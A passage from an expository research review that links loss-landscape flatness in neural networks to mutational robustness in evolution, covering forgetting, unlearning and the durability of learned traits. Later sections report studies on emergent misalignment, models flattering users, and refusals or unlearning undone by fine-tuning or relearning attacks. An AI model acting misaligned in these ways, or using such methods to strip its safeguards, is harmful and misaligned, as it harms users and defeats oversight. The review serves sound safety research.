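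However, using F this way can remove too much information about curvature. When a network's predicted probabilities match the data, F equals the Hessian, so every curved direction has a curvature of exactly 1 relative to F, and the measure gives only the number of curved directions. F also assigns zero length to steps along a set of equivalent solutions, so it can't serve as an ordinary distance there.

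The learning coefficient λ also doesn't depend on how steep the curved directions are. Smooth, reversible changes of coordinates leave it unchanged because they stretch small volumes near a solution by a factor that stays between two positive limits, which affects the constant in the volume formula but not the exponent. λ therefore can't be used to predict how much damage noise of a given size would do.

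The two-weight network, which should satisfy ab = 1, shows how these measures behave:

| Measure | a = 1, b = 1 | a = 10, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian trace | 2 | 100.01 |
| Adaptive sharpness, averaged (Σ wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ) | 2 | 2 |
| Relative flatness of the last layer | 1 | 1 |
| Fisher–Rao norm | 2 | 2 |
| Learning coefficient λ | ½ | ½ |

If the network has to triple its input, the three middle measures rise to 18, 9 and 6 because they depend on how steep the function is. λ doesn't depend on steepness, so it is still ½.

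Some of the degeneracy that λ does detect comes from the architecture. In a ReLU network with 1,000 active hidden units, rescaling each unit separately gives 1,000 flat directions, whatever function the network computes. If all the other directions are curved, these lower λ by 500. Other degeneracy is specific to a solution. Levine's example is a weight matrix with a column of zeros, which lets the corresponding row of the matrix before it change freely. Architectural degeneracy mostly cancels when we compare solutions within one architecture, but not when we compare two architectures.

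Transformers have symmetries that weight-by-weight scaling cannot correct for. Each attention head multiplies two matrices to determine which words to attend to. We can multiply one by any invertible matrix and the other by a matching inverse without changing the result. If the head has 64 dimensions, this gives 4,096 free directions, and adaptive sharpness accounts for only the 64 that rescale single dimensions. Da Silva and colleagues therefore treat all equivalent settings as a single point and measure steps along the shortest paths between such points. In practice they approximate these paths, and their measure, called geodesic sharpness, corrects only for the symmetries they build into it.

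### Whether the repaired measures predict generalisation

Da Silva and colleagues report that adaptive measures work quite well for convolutional networks on small images but tend to fail for transformers and larger datasets. They found a strong correlation between geodesic sharpness and generalisation in vision transformers and language models. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) also claims that its new measure correlates strongly with generalisation. In both cases, the people who proposed the measure also tested it, and they could have chosen its details with such correlations in mind.

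Mason-Williams and colleagues tested existing measures instead and got less favourable results. They trained two kinds of convolutional network and a vision transformer on standard image datasets, with and without three common techniques for improving generalisation: weight decay, altered copies of the training images, and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a network to keep its loss low at the worst nearby point. The networks trained with these techniques often generalised better but were sharper by both the Fisher–Rao norm and relative flatness. Their confidence also tended to match their accuracy more closely, and they tended to handle corrupted images better.

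Flatter networks generalised better when trained without SAM or altered images, but there was no such pattern among networks trained with them. A correlation within one training method can therefore disappear or reverse when we compare methods.

Confidence may explain part of this. For a two-class network that gives the correct answer probability p, the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output is p(1 − p). This is 900 times as large at p = 0.9 as at p = 0.9999, although the network chooses the same class. A network that becomes very confident on its training images can therefore look flat. Techniques that prevent overconfidence would make it look sharper, even if they improved its predictions on new images. Neither measure corrects for this, because changing the network's confidence changes the function it computes and so is not a symmetry of the weights.

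Sharpness also depends on the shape of the function a network learns. In simple two-class problems, Mason-Williams and colleagues moved the classes closer to the boundary between them and found sharper solutions, even when the networks generalised perfectly. This agrees with the linear network, where a steeper function requires a larger trace.

Theory doesn't give a general rule either. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, studied two-layer ReLU networks. They proved that the flattest solutions generalise for some combinations of data and architecture. For others, some of the flattest solutions don't generalise, and algorithms that reduce sharpness sometimes find bad solutions and sometimes good ones.

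*Rényi Sharpness* also reproduces a theorem by Foret and colleagues, who developed SAM. Under this theorem, the expected loss on new data is at most the worst training loss within a distance ρ of the weights, plus a penalty that grows with the weights' length relative to ρ. This doesn't contradict Dinh and colleagues' argument, because an upper bound can be far too high for a sharp network that generalises well. But the bound is too weak to explain much. For a million weights with a total length of 100ρ and 50,000 training examples, the penalty is about 14, so the bound doesn't limit an error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway.

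The best evidence that flatness plays a causal role comes from grokking. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, Han and colleagues (2025) prevented relative flatness from improving during training and found that this kept networks from moving beyond memorisation. This intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation, but their method of limiting flatness could also have slowed learning in other ways.

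### Steps that training itself supplies

All these repairs try to make flatness a property of the function the network computes. But training changes the network's weights by definite amounts, so a measure that depends on coordinates may be the right one for predicting where training goes.

In the two-weight network, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 make identical predictions, but gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.05 is stable only at the first. Invariant measures of flatness don't reflect this difference. At an ordinary learning rate, gradient descent would also leave Dinh and colleagues' extremely sharp solutions after the slightest disturbance.

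The two settings also differ in prior density. If each weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density at a = 10, b = 0.1 is e^(−49) times the density at a = b = 1. The prior also makes the infinite volume in Dinh and colleagues' argument finite, because it assigns very little probability to weights far from zero.

Each process therefore has its own step size, which combines with the curvature h to give a number that doesn't depend on the units:

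| Process | What sets the step | Number that combines step and curvature |
|---|---|---|
| Mutating population | Mutation size σ | σ√h |
| Gradient descent | Learning rate η | ηh |
| Bayesian posterior with n examples | Prior width s | ns²h |

If we measure a weight in units ten times smaller, its curvature falls by a factor of 100. To describe the same training run, we must multiply η by 100, and to describe the same prior, we must multiply s by ten. A Bayesian who converts the prior this way gets the same posterior over functions in any coordinates. But rewriting a network in new coordinates while keeping the old learning rate produces a different training algorithm, which may tend to find different solutions.

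The main difference from mutation is that engineers choose the coordinates in which a network takes its steps, whereas changing the notation for DNA doesn't change how it mutates. Engineers can also change the step size during training, and some techniques change it automatically. In weight normalisation, for example, a vector v sets the direction of a weight vector. Doubling the length of v leaves the function the same, but each gradient step then turns v through only about a quarter of the angle.

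So a coordinate-dependent measure can be meaningful once the architecture, optimiser and settings are fixed. This answers the objection that such a measure is arbitrary, but it doesn't show that flat solutions generalise. The step size explains why training avoids certain weights, even though those weights would generalise as well as any others that compute the same function.

### The same problem in genotypes

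Different genotypes can also produce the same phenotype but differ in robustness, so a fitness landscape drawn over phenotypes doesn't determine how flat the peaks are in genotype space. Mehra and Hintze (2024), in *Reducing Epistasis and Pleiotropy Can Avoid the Survival of the Flattest Tragedy*, studied this in simulated organisms with 20 traits, each either 0 or 1.

Earlier models of survival of the flattest used a direct encoding, in which the genotype is simply the list of traits. Mehra and Hintze used an indirect one. Each organism has 20 genes with expression values between −1 and 1, and a 20 × 20 matrix of weights that set how strongly each gene affects each trait. To compute a trait, the program multiplies each gene's value by its weight for that trait and adds the results. The trait is 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Direct encoding is the special case in which each gene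 affects only its own trait and the matrix can't mutate.

This encoding has a scaling symmetry much like that of a ReLU network. Halving every expression value halves every sum without changing its sign, so the phenotype stays the same. Whether this makes the organism easier to damage depends on how mutation changes the values.

The simulated landscape had a high peak of fitness 1 and a lower, broader peak of fitness 0.6 to 0.9, ten traits away. Changing one trait at the high peak usually halved fitness, and changing two reduced it to zero. On the lower peak, fitness fell gradually and reached zero only after five changes. Half of each population started on each peak. As with direct encoding, small populations lost the high peak at lower mutation rates than large ones. Populations also lost the high peak at lower mutation rates when the lower peak was almost as high.

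Mehra and Hintze then changed the encoding while keeping the phenotype fixed. They measured epistasis, the number of genes that affect a trait, and pleiotropy, the number of traits that a gene affects. Starting from random organisms, they repeatedly generated mutants with the same phenotype and kept those with less epistasis or pleiotropy. In other runs, they kept those with more. After 100 or 1,000 rounds, they put the modified organisms in the two-peak landscape. Reducing epistasis or pleiotropy raised the maximum mutation rate at which organisms could stay on the high peak, and increasing either lowered it.

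The phenotype and the fitness landscape were the same in every case, so the encoding alone changed how flat the peak was under mutation. Dinh and colleagues did something similar when they sharpened a minimum without changing the network's function. In biology, this dependence on the encoding does not undermine the idea of flatness, because mutational robustness is a property of genotypes.

Reducing epistasis and reducing pleiotropy had almost identical effects, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters. This is unsurprising, because both are measured by counting the same links between genes and traits, and removing a link lowers both.

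The result is also partly built into the method. The program counts a link between a gene and a trait if switching the gene's value from −1 to 1 changes the trait. If the switch doesn't change the trait, no value in between can either, so mutations in that gene's expression are harmless to the trait by definition. The result isn't automatic for mutations in the matrix, which contains 400 of the 420 numbers in the genotype. Mehra and Hintze also selected the simpler encodings themselves and stress that this procedure doesn't model evolution, so the experiment doesn't show that a population under heavy mutation would evolve such encodings on its own.

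## Random weight noise and directed weight updates

A trained network can tolerate heavy random noise in its weights and still fail after a tiny change in the wrong direction. To see why, suppose the weights sit at a minimum of the loss and move a distance r. Let uᵢ be the component of the direction along the i-th curvature hᵢ, so that the squares of all the components add up to 1. By the earlier quadratic formula, the loss rises by about

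½r² Σ hᵢuᵢ².

A random direction in d dimensions favours no component, so each square averages 1/d. The average rise is therefore

½r² · tr(H)/d,

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures. A step along the steepest direction raises the loss by ½r²h_max, where h_max is the largest curvature.

If the network has a billion weights, a trace of 10,000 and a largest curvature of 100, a random step of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.000005. A step of the same length along the direction of largest curvature raises it by 50, which is ten million times as much. (A real loss probably wouldn't stay quadratic that far, but the ratio is the same for shorter steps.) If no curvature is negative, testing more random directions wouldn't reveal this danger, because the increase in loss from different random steps has a standard deviation of at most 14 percent of its average.

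Noise tests usually use much longer steps. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in each of a billion weights has a total length of about 32, and here it would raise the loss by 0.005. A step of length 0.01 along the steepest direction would raise the loss by the same amount.

Training that reduces the effect of random noise on the loss can still leave the model vulnerable to directed steps. If training flattened every direction except the steepest, noise would raise the loss only one hundredth as much, but the worst step would still raise it by 50.

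The invented maximum curvature of 100 is plausible given measured values. *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion* (2026) found a largest curvature of about 217 in a small language model, and *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) found largest curvatures between 2.35 and 16.26 in four small image-recognition experiments. These values depend on the coordinates of the weights, so they are only a rough guide to other networks.

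### Behaviours that are not at their own optimum

Training minimises the loss over all the data, not the error on each skill, so a skill's score can have a nonzero slope g at the trained weights. Even the overall loss may not be at a minimum. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (2026) estimated the loss curvatures of a language model with 120 billion weights and found some that were large and negative, though it calls the result only indicative because the model's training data are unknown.

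For short steps, the slope matters more than the curvature. A step of length r straight down the slope lowers the score by r‖g‖. A random step typically changes it by r‖g‖/√d, and is as likely to raise it as to lower it. With a billion weights, the directed step has about 32,000 times the effect.

Random noise can still change a skill noticeably if it is large enough. Noise of standard deviation σ in every weight has length σ√d, so its typical first-order effect is σ‖g‖, however many weights there are. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tried 1,000 random changes to Qwen2.5 language models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. In the larger models, many of the changes improved accuracy on some task, often while lowering it on others.

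*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models. For each, it drew 300 random changes, kept the 20 that scored best on a set of school mathematics problems, and tested those on new problems. Some of the changes still helped in 12 of the models, and on average about a fifth of the 20 did. Keeping the best of many random changes is a directed update, because the scores determine which changes survive.

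### The old curvature along the new gradient

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data, doesn't look for the direction that does the most damage to old abilities. It follows the gradient g of the new loss. If the old loss is at a minimum with Hessian H, a first step of length r raises it by

½r² · gᵀHg/‖g‖².

The fraction is the curvature of the old loss along the new gradient. In the billion-weight example, suppose 1 percent of the gradient's squared length lies along the steepest direction and the rest lies in flat ones. The curvature along the gradient is then 1, and a step of length 1 raises the old loss by 0.5. This increase is a hundredth of the worst case but 100,000 times the increase from a random step.

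*On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this alignment in small networks that learned one task and then another. Updates from training on the second task did on the order of 1,000 times as much damage to the first as random steps of the same length did on average. Nearly 10 percent of an update lay along the steepest 0.06 percent of directions. The alignment appeared even when the first task was recognising photographs and the second was judging the sentiment of text.

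It is surprising that training on a new task moves the weights in directions where the old task's loss is steep, since few directions are. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the weight matrices learned on the old task, which pass a few patterns strongly and most others weakly. The old loss is steep in directions that affect the strong patterns. The new task's gradient passes through the same matrices, so it lies mostly in those directions too. In their deep linear networks, the effect grew with depth and was minimal with a single layer.

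They also tested this explanation by changing the training method. Existing methods restrict new updates to avoid patterns in the old task's inputs. Adding a similar restriction on the signals sent backwards through the network, along with techniques that help the network learn new tasks, reduced forgetting by a further 10.8 percent on average. This supports their explanation, although the experiments used networks far smaller than current language models.

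An update can also start in harmless directions and turn towards harmful ones. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that damage to an earlier skill then initially grows at least as fast as the fourth power of fine-tuning time. If the path bends at a steady rate, its displacement in the steep directions grows as the square of time, and the damage grows as the square of that displacement. Doubling the length of a short run could therefore do 16 times the damage, so a test that stops early could miss most of it.

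### Noise and fine-tuning in language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared random and directed changes of equal length in models with about 7 to 8 billion weights. Under random noise, Qwen2.5-7B's score on a coding test fell slowly and then collapsed:

| Standard deviation of the noise | Coding score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
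| 0.002 | 0.86 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 |
| 0.006 | 0 |

Along the worst direction found, every measured ability had collapsed at the shortest distance tested. The damage from fine-tuning was between that of the worst direction and that of a random one. When the new data resembled the model's earlier training data, the update did about as much damage as a random update. When the new data was less similar, performance fell at a shorter distance.

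Performance stays level before the collapse partly because each answer is scored as right or wrong. The probability a model assigns to the right answer can therefore fall without lowering the model's score. When performance was measured by that probability instead, it declined smoothly.

Tolerance of noise does guarantee some protection against every possible update, but very little. Chen and colleagues adapt a theorem about the average score of a model under noise. If this average is 90 percent with noise of standard deviation σ, an update of length Δ can lower it to no less than

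Φ(1.28 − Δ/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For one benchmark, they report that Qwen2.5-7B meets this condition with σ = 0.003. The guaranteed score drops to 50 percent once Δ reaches 0.0038, whereas the noise itself has a length of about 250. The theorem therefore covers directed updates only about 1/65,000 as long as the noise, because the noise spreads its length over 7 billion directions.

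### Flatness training and forgetting

In practice, training a model to tolerate noise seems to help more than the theorem guarantees. Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 127 million weights, adding random noise to the weights at each step. After fine-tuning, this model had lost less of its earlier ability than models trained with ordinary Adam, a form of dropout, or SAM, which trains against the worst nearby setting of the weights.

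This is compatible with the derivation. Training under noise of standard deviation σ adds about ½σ²tr(H) to the loss, and one direction of curvature 100 contributes as much to the trace as a million directions of curvature 0.0001. Lowering the trace can therefore flatten the steep directions too, but is not guaranteed to.

Chen and colleagues treat the damage from random noise as an upper limit on the damage from harmless fine-tuning, because fine-tuning aims to improve the model. But an update can improve performance on new data without preserving old abilities. In their own test, fine-tuning on the more distant dataset did more damage than noise of the same length. The limit can hold in practice if the noise is much longer than the fine-tuning update.

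Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, ran a much larger set of experiments with SAM. They pretrained language models with 20 million to 150 million weights, fine-tuned them on five datasets, and compared models that had learned the new data equally well. When they fine-tuned a 60-million-weight model on computer code, its loss on the pretraining data rose by 0.1 if it had been pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 if it had been pretrained the ordinary way. Adding random noise to the weights also harmed the SAM models less, as did rounding the weights to 4 bits, a common way to reduce the computing resources a model needs.

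They then took OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained it on 50 billion more with or without SAM. The SAM version scored slightly lower before any changes, 42.9 against 43.2 on average across benchmarks. But it lost less afterwards:

| Later change | Reduction in lost performance with SAM |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on MetaMath | 31% |
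| Fine-tuning on StackMathQA | 22% |
| Fine-tuning on Tülu-3, a set of instructions | 35% |
| Fine-tuning on MusicPile, a set of texts about music | No improvement |
| Rounding to 4 bits | 40% |

Watts and colleagues also measured the curvature of the old loss along the fine-tuning update in the 60-million-weight model. Both SAM and higher learning rates during pretraining lowered it. This is the right quantity to measure, but it doesn't explain all of the benefit. After long pretraining, the quadratic formula predicted much more forgetting than they observed, especially in models trained without SAM. The direction of the update also depends on the model, so SAM may have changed that direction as well as the curvature along it.

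### Longer pretraining

A model can become more fragile as it improves. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens performed better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was up to 3 percent worse than the other at following instructions and about 2 percent worse on a reasoning test.

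Those versions came from a single run, so they also differed in learning rate. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues trained separate models for each amount of data, with 15 million to 90 million weights, and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The same amount of random noise did more damage to models that had trained longer. For a given amount of noise, the noisy model's performance first improved with more pretraining and then got worse.

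They explain this with a two-layer linear network, which learns strong patterns before weak ones. Learning a pattern of strength s lowers the loss by s², but it also requires larger weights in both layers, which amplify any noise. In a network of width k, noise of standard deviation σ then raises the loss by an extra 2kσ²s. Learning the pattern therefore lowers the loss under noise only if s is greater than 2kσ². With a width of 100 and noise of 0.05, learning a pattern of strength 1 lowers the loss under noise, while learning one of strength 0.3 raises it. With enough training, the network reaches patterns so weak that learning them raises its loss under noise.

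Other results suggest that the amount of data isn't always the cause. Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, tracked the damage from rounding in models with up to 32 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. The damage grew when the learning rate fell, largely regardless of how much data the model had seen. Watts and colleagues likewise found that a shorter final period of falling learning rates made models more robust. Springer and colleagues didn't find worse results after longer pretraining of a 7-billion-weight OLMo model on up to 3 trillion tokens.

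Chen and colleagues report the opposite trend, with their GPT-2 model becoming more tolerant of noise throughout training. That run used about 160 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-1B had seen about 3,000 per weight by the end of training. The amount of training can't fully explain the disagreement, although tolerance might rise early and fall later, because Springer and colleagues' small models were already becoming more sensitive at roughly the same ratio as the GPT-2 run.

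The choice of optimiser also matters. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, compared Muon with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, in nearly 600 pretraining runs. Muon always reached a lower pretraining loss. It also gave the better balance between learning and forgetting after fine-tuning when there was little pretraining data, but AdamW gave the better balance when there was more. On StackMathQA, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 tokens per weight in models with 30 million weights, and at only 10 tokens per weight in models with 600 million.

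To explain the reversal, they measure how far a model's score for the right next word lies above the average score for the wrong words, divided by the spread of the wrong words' scores. This ratio was higher for Muon with little data and for AdamW with a lot. It is a useful correlate, but the guarantee they derive from it is weak. With a ratio of 5 and noise as large as the spread, it would still allow over 5,000 of 50,000 wrong words to overtake the right one.

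### Keeping unlearned knowledge from returning

Unlearning trains a model to lose particular knowledge, such as hazardous or private information, while keeping the rest. The lost knowledge often returns after a little further training. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this by making the unlearning hold even when the weights change slightly. Their experiment compares random and directed weight changes. They trained one version against random noise and another, using SAM, against the small change that would best restore the knowledge.

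They tested a 7-billion-weight model on questions about hazardous biology, where a higher error rate means more successful unlearning:

| Error rate | Ordinary unlearning | Trained against random noise | Trained against the worst nearby change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| After the mildest further training | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| After further training on the most examples | 37% | 41% | 45% |
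| After the most passes over a few examples | 37% | 42% | 59% |

Training against the worst change worked best, as the derivation suggests. But it had limited effect when the further training used more examples, probably because the weights then moved well beyond the small region that SAM protected. Widening the region tenfold interfered with the unlearning. Both methods also slightly reduced accuracy on general knowledge, from 44 percent to 42 percent with SAM and 41 percent with random noise.

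Unlearning needs two kinds of flatness. When the weights change slightly, the loss should stay low on retained knowledge and high on forgotten knowledge. *SAUL* (2026) therefore looks for a different worst-case weight change for each.

*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that rounding an unlearned model's weights to 4 bits was enough to bring back much of the forgotten knowledge. This may be because unlearning moves many weights only slightly. If it moves a weight from 0.312 to 0.314, rounding to two decimal places turns both values into 0.31 and the change disappears. Rounding ignores the training objective, but its errors can still move the weights back towards the original model, so random noise is a poor test of whether unlearning will survive rounding.

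*Downgrade to Upgrade* (2025) considers both deliberate retraining and rounding, and reports that simpler optimisers make unlearning more robust.

### Hidden variation in robust populations

Mutation is random, but selection moves a population in a particular direction. A trait that tolerates mutation can therefore still disappear when the environment changes and selection favours something else. Robustness may speed up this change, because a robust population can accumulate cryptic genetic variation, which has no effect now but becomes useful later.

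The 18-base RNA molecules from the earlier simulations show both sides of the argument. A single sequence has 54 possible mutants. A population spread over 1,000 sequences with the same shape has up to 54,000 distinct mutants, so it is more likely to be one mutation away from something useful. But a robust sequence with 24 neutral neighbours has only 30 mutants with a different shape, while a fragile one with 5 neutral neighbours has 49. If the environment changed before the population had spread out, the fragile sequence would give selection more shape-changing mutants to act on.

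An experiment on a fluorescent protein supports the idea that hidden variation helps populations adapt. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes how researchers let mutations that didn't affect the protein's function build up in its gene in *E. coli*, then selected for a change from yellow to green. Populations with this hidden variation adapted faster. Yellow fluorescence's robustness to the accumulated mutations didn't protect it from selection for green.

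Hidden genetic variation isn't always useful when it is expressed. Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, masks the effects of many mutations. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* reports that inhibiting Hsp90 in genetically diverse yeast strains improved growth in some cases and worsened it in others. Colizzi and Hogeweg cite a predator–prey simulation in which prey became less robust, which is evidence against a general benefit from robustness.

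Even when robust organisms adapt well, robustness may not be the reason. *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability* discusses the possibility that organisms evolve ways of coping with variable environments, such as adjusting which genes are active. These could also happen to compensate for mutations. A robust population might then adapt quickly because of this flexibility, whether or not it held more hidden variation.

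## Which learned traits should be robust

A language model may write working code, refuse dangerous requests and flatter its users, and a change to its weights can destroy one of these traits while leaving the others intact. The mechanisms behind flatness favour weights that keep the training loss low, or fitness high, when something disturbs them. These mechanisms should therefore protect a trait only as far as the loss or fitness depends on it.

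To make this more precise, we can divide the training loss into parts, L = Σ p_k L_k, where L_k is the average loss on examples that call for trait k, and p_k is the share of such examples. Let H_k be the Hessian of L_k. Training with random noise in the weights then adds about

½ Σ p_k tr(C H_k)

to the loss, where C is the covariance matrix of the noise. The pressure to flatten L_k is proportional to p_k, so a trait that matters in one example in 10,000 gets very little protection. C matters too, because noise that never moves the weights in some direction does nothing to flatten the loss in that direction. Whether anyone wants the trait doesn't enter the formula. If flattery lowers the training loss, noise protects it just as it would protect honesty.

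Wang and Murfet trained language models with 3 million weights and varied how much one ability counted in the loss. The ability was predicting that a repeated phrase will continue as it did before, which depends on a few attention heads known together as the induction circuit. The researchers multiplied the loss on the relevant words by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. At 0, the circuit almost entirely failed to form. At 4, it formed earlier, and the models often had three of the heads that do the copying, where ordinary models had one or sometimes two. Giving an ability a larger share of the loss therefore seems to produce more redundancy, but the researchers didn't add noise to the finished models to test whether the extra heads made the ability more robust.

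### Traits that no longer affect the loss

In an evolving population, mutation keeps damaging a trait even after selection stops maintaining it. If the trait needs ten exact sites and the error rate is one in a thousand per site per generation, only about one lineage in 22,000 will have no mutations at those sites after 1,000 generations.

A network won't necessarily lose an unused trait this way. If no example's loss depends on the weights behind the trait, their gradient is zero on every minibatch, and plain SGD leaves them unchanged. Weight decay would slowly shrink them. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay setting of 0.1, for example, they would lose about 63 percent of their size in 10,000 steps. But most weights probably serve several purposes, so training is more likely to damage an unused trait by changing its weights to serve another purpose.

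An experiment by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, may show this kind of damage. They fine-tuned models on chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answers. Both datasets made the models give more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but the downvoted answers had a larger effect. Good chemistry answers shouldn't teach a model to be harmful, so training on the upvoted answers may have weakened the models' earlier safety training as a side effect. Alternatively, the models may have picked up a blunter forum style, which the language models judging their answers scored lower.

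### Redundant traits and precise ones

Suppose a network has three circuits that can each produce a trait alone, and random noise independently breaks each one 10 percent of the time. The trait then fails only 0.1 percent of the time. If it needed all three circuits, it would fail 27 percent of the time. Redundancy helps much less against a directed update, because a gradient that lowers the trait's score can weaken all three circuits at once.

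Chen and colleagues also used their noise tests to compare individual abilities. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, safety tolerated about as much noise as basic language ability, while coding tolerated less. In a Mistral model of similar size, safety was much more fragile than basic language ability. Robustness therefore depends on how a particular model acquired a trait, so we can't say that safety is robust or fragile in general.

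The tests could also explain part of the difference between abilities. A program usually fails if any important part of it is wrong, whereas a refusal may need only a few words. Suppose noise lowers the chance of getting each word right from 99.9 to 99 percent. The chance of getting 100 words right then falls from 90 to 37 percent, but for ten words only from 99 to 90 percent. Coding could therefore look more fragile even if its weights were no more precise.

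Chen and colleagues estimate, with 99 percent confidence, that more than 90 percent of random directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. Testing 44 random directions without a failure would be enough to support this claim. If this much noise damages the model's other abilities, it might seem safe partly because it can no longer give useful answers, including harmful ones. A test of whether refusals are robust should also check that the model can still answer harmless questions.

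Further training can remove trained refusals even from a model that tolerates random noise well. Chen and colleagues found that training on harmful examples quickly lowered Qwen's safety score while its mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up. *AsFT* (2025) describes the region of safe weights as narrower in some directions than in others.

### Which of two solutions survives

If two solutions fit the training data equally well, then by the volume argument, training should favour the more degenerate one. Wang and Murfet tested this with the networks that judge strings of brackets, which can learn either to check the nesting or to count the brackets. They measured accuracy on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, which only the nesting rule classifies correctly. Average accuracy across 100 networks was 31 percent with the original training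 data. It fell to 0.4 percent with data designed to raise the learning coefficient λ of the nesting rule, and rose to 49.7 percent with data designed to raise λ for the counting rule.

The second change in the data worked, though not for the predicted reason. Estimated λ fell for both rules, but it fell more for the nesting rule, which still shifted the comparison in that rule's favour. The results support using λ to predict which rule training will find, but they don't show which rule would last longer if someone later disturbed the weights. Training on the original data also mostly produced the rule the developers wouldn't want.

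#### General and narrow misalignment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a large language model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. A narrow solution, in which the model misbehaves only when it writes code, would have fit the training data equally well. But a narrow solution has to distinguish coding from everything else, which might require more precise weights. If so, the general solution, in which the model misbehaves more broadly, would occupy more volume in weight space and should be more stable under noise.

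According to Zhang and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of solution and found the general one much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. The volume argument predicts this result if the general solution's stability comes from its volume.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for a less harmful solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment on other questions. The largest difference in alignment between such runs shrank as they collected more answers, as we would expect if it came mostly from sampling error. But every run started from the same model and used the same data, so the runs may all have reached the same solution. The experiment suggests that a narrow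 solution is hard to find this way, but it doesn't test how stable such a solution would be.

There may also be no single general solution. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activations to measure how close 822 prompts were to the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning, models gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. Models that were only prompted to act evil did not show this pattern. Predictions for a single prompt would be less accurate, because these correlations use averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and come from the network layer where the relationship was strongest.

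Li and colleagues also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content, for example by rewriting bad medical advice as code. This cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent on average. They then compared the directions in activation space that separated misaligned behaviour from aligned behaviour in different models:

| Fine-tuning datasets compared | Model | Average cosine similarity |
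|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen | 0.46 |

A similarity of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made that model more misaligned.

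These results are evidence that misaligned models don't all share one broad region. Each dataset could still have a general solution wider than its narrow one, because directions in activation space don't measure volume in weight space. A more direct test would train a general and a narrow model to the same loss, add the same noise to both, and see which kind of misbehaviour disappears first.

Pretraining could also matter. In a synthetic setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of an unwanted version of several tasks a model saw in pretraining, from 32.5 to 100 percent. It then trained the model for eight steps to give the unwanted version of one hard task in one domain. With more exposure in pretraining, the ratio of the change in other domains to the change in the trained domain rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. This suggests that a trait spreads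 more easily when pretraining has already built much of what the trait depends on, but it doesn't show that the trait then lasts longer.

### Return to pretrained behaviour

Alignment training, which teaches a pretrained model to be helpful and harmless, uses far less data than pretraining. Ji, Wang and colleagues argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) that aligned models therefore tend to return to their pretrained behaviour during further training. They call this elasticity and compare it to a stretched spring.

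The theory treats a model as a way of compressing all its data. When a small new dataset is added, the fit to each older dataset worsens at a rate inversely proportional to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are 10,000 times as large as the alignment data, the fit to the alignment data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. However, the theorem assumes that the model fits all the datasets together. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data, so the pretraining data no longer contribute to the loss.

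The experiments partly support the idea. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models trained on more of the first kind started with higher scores, but their scores fell faster. The decline then slowed, which the researchers interpret as the models approaching their pretrained behaviour. The initial fall was faster in larger Qwen models, across sizes from 0.5 to 7 billion weights, and in versions of TinyLlama pretrained on more data.

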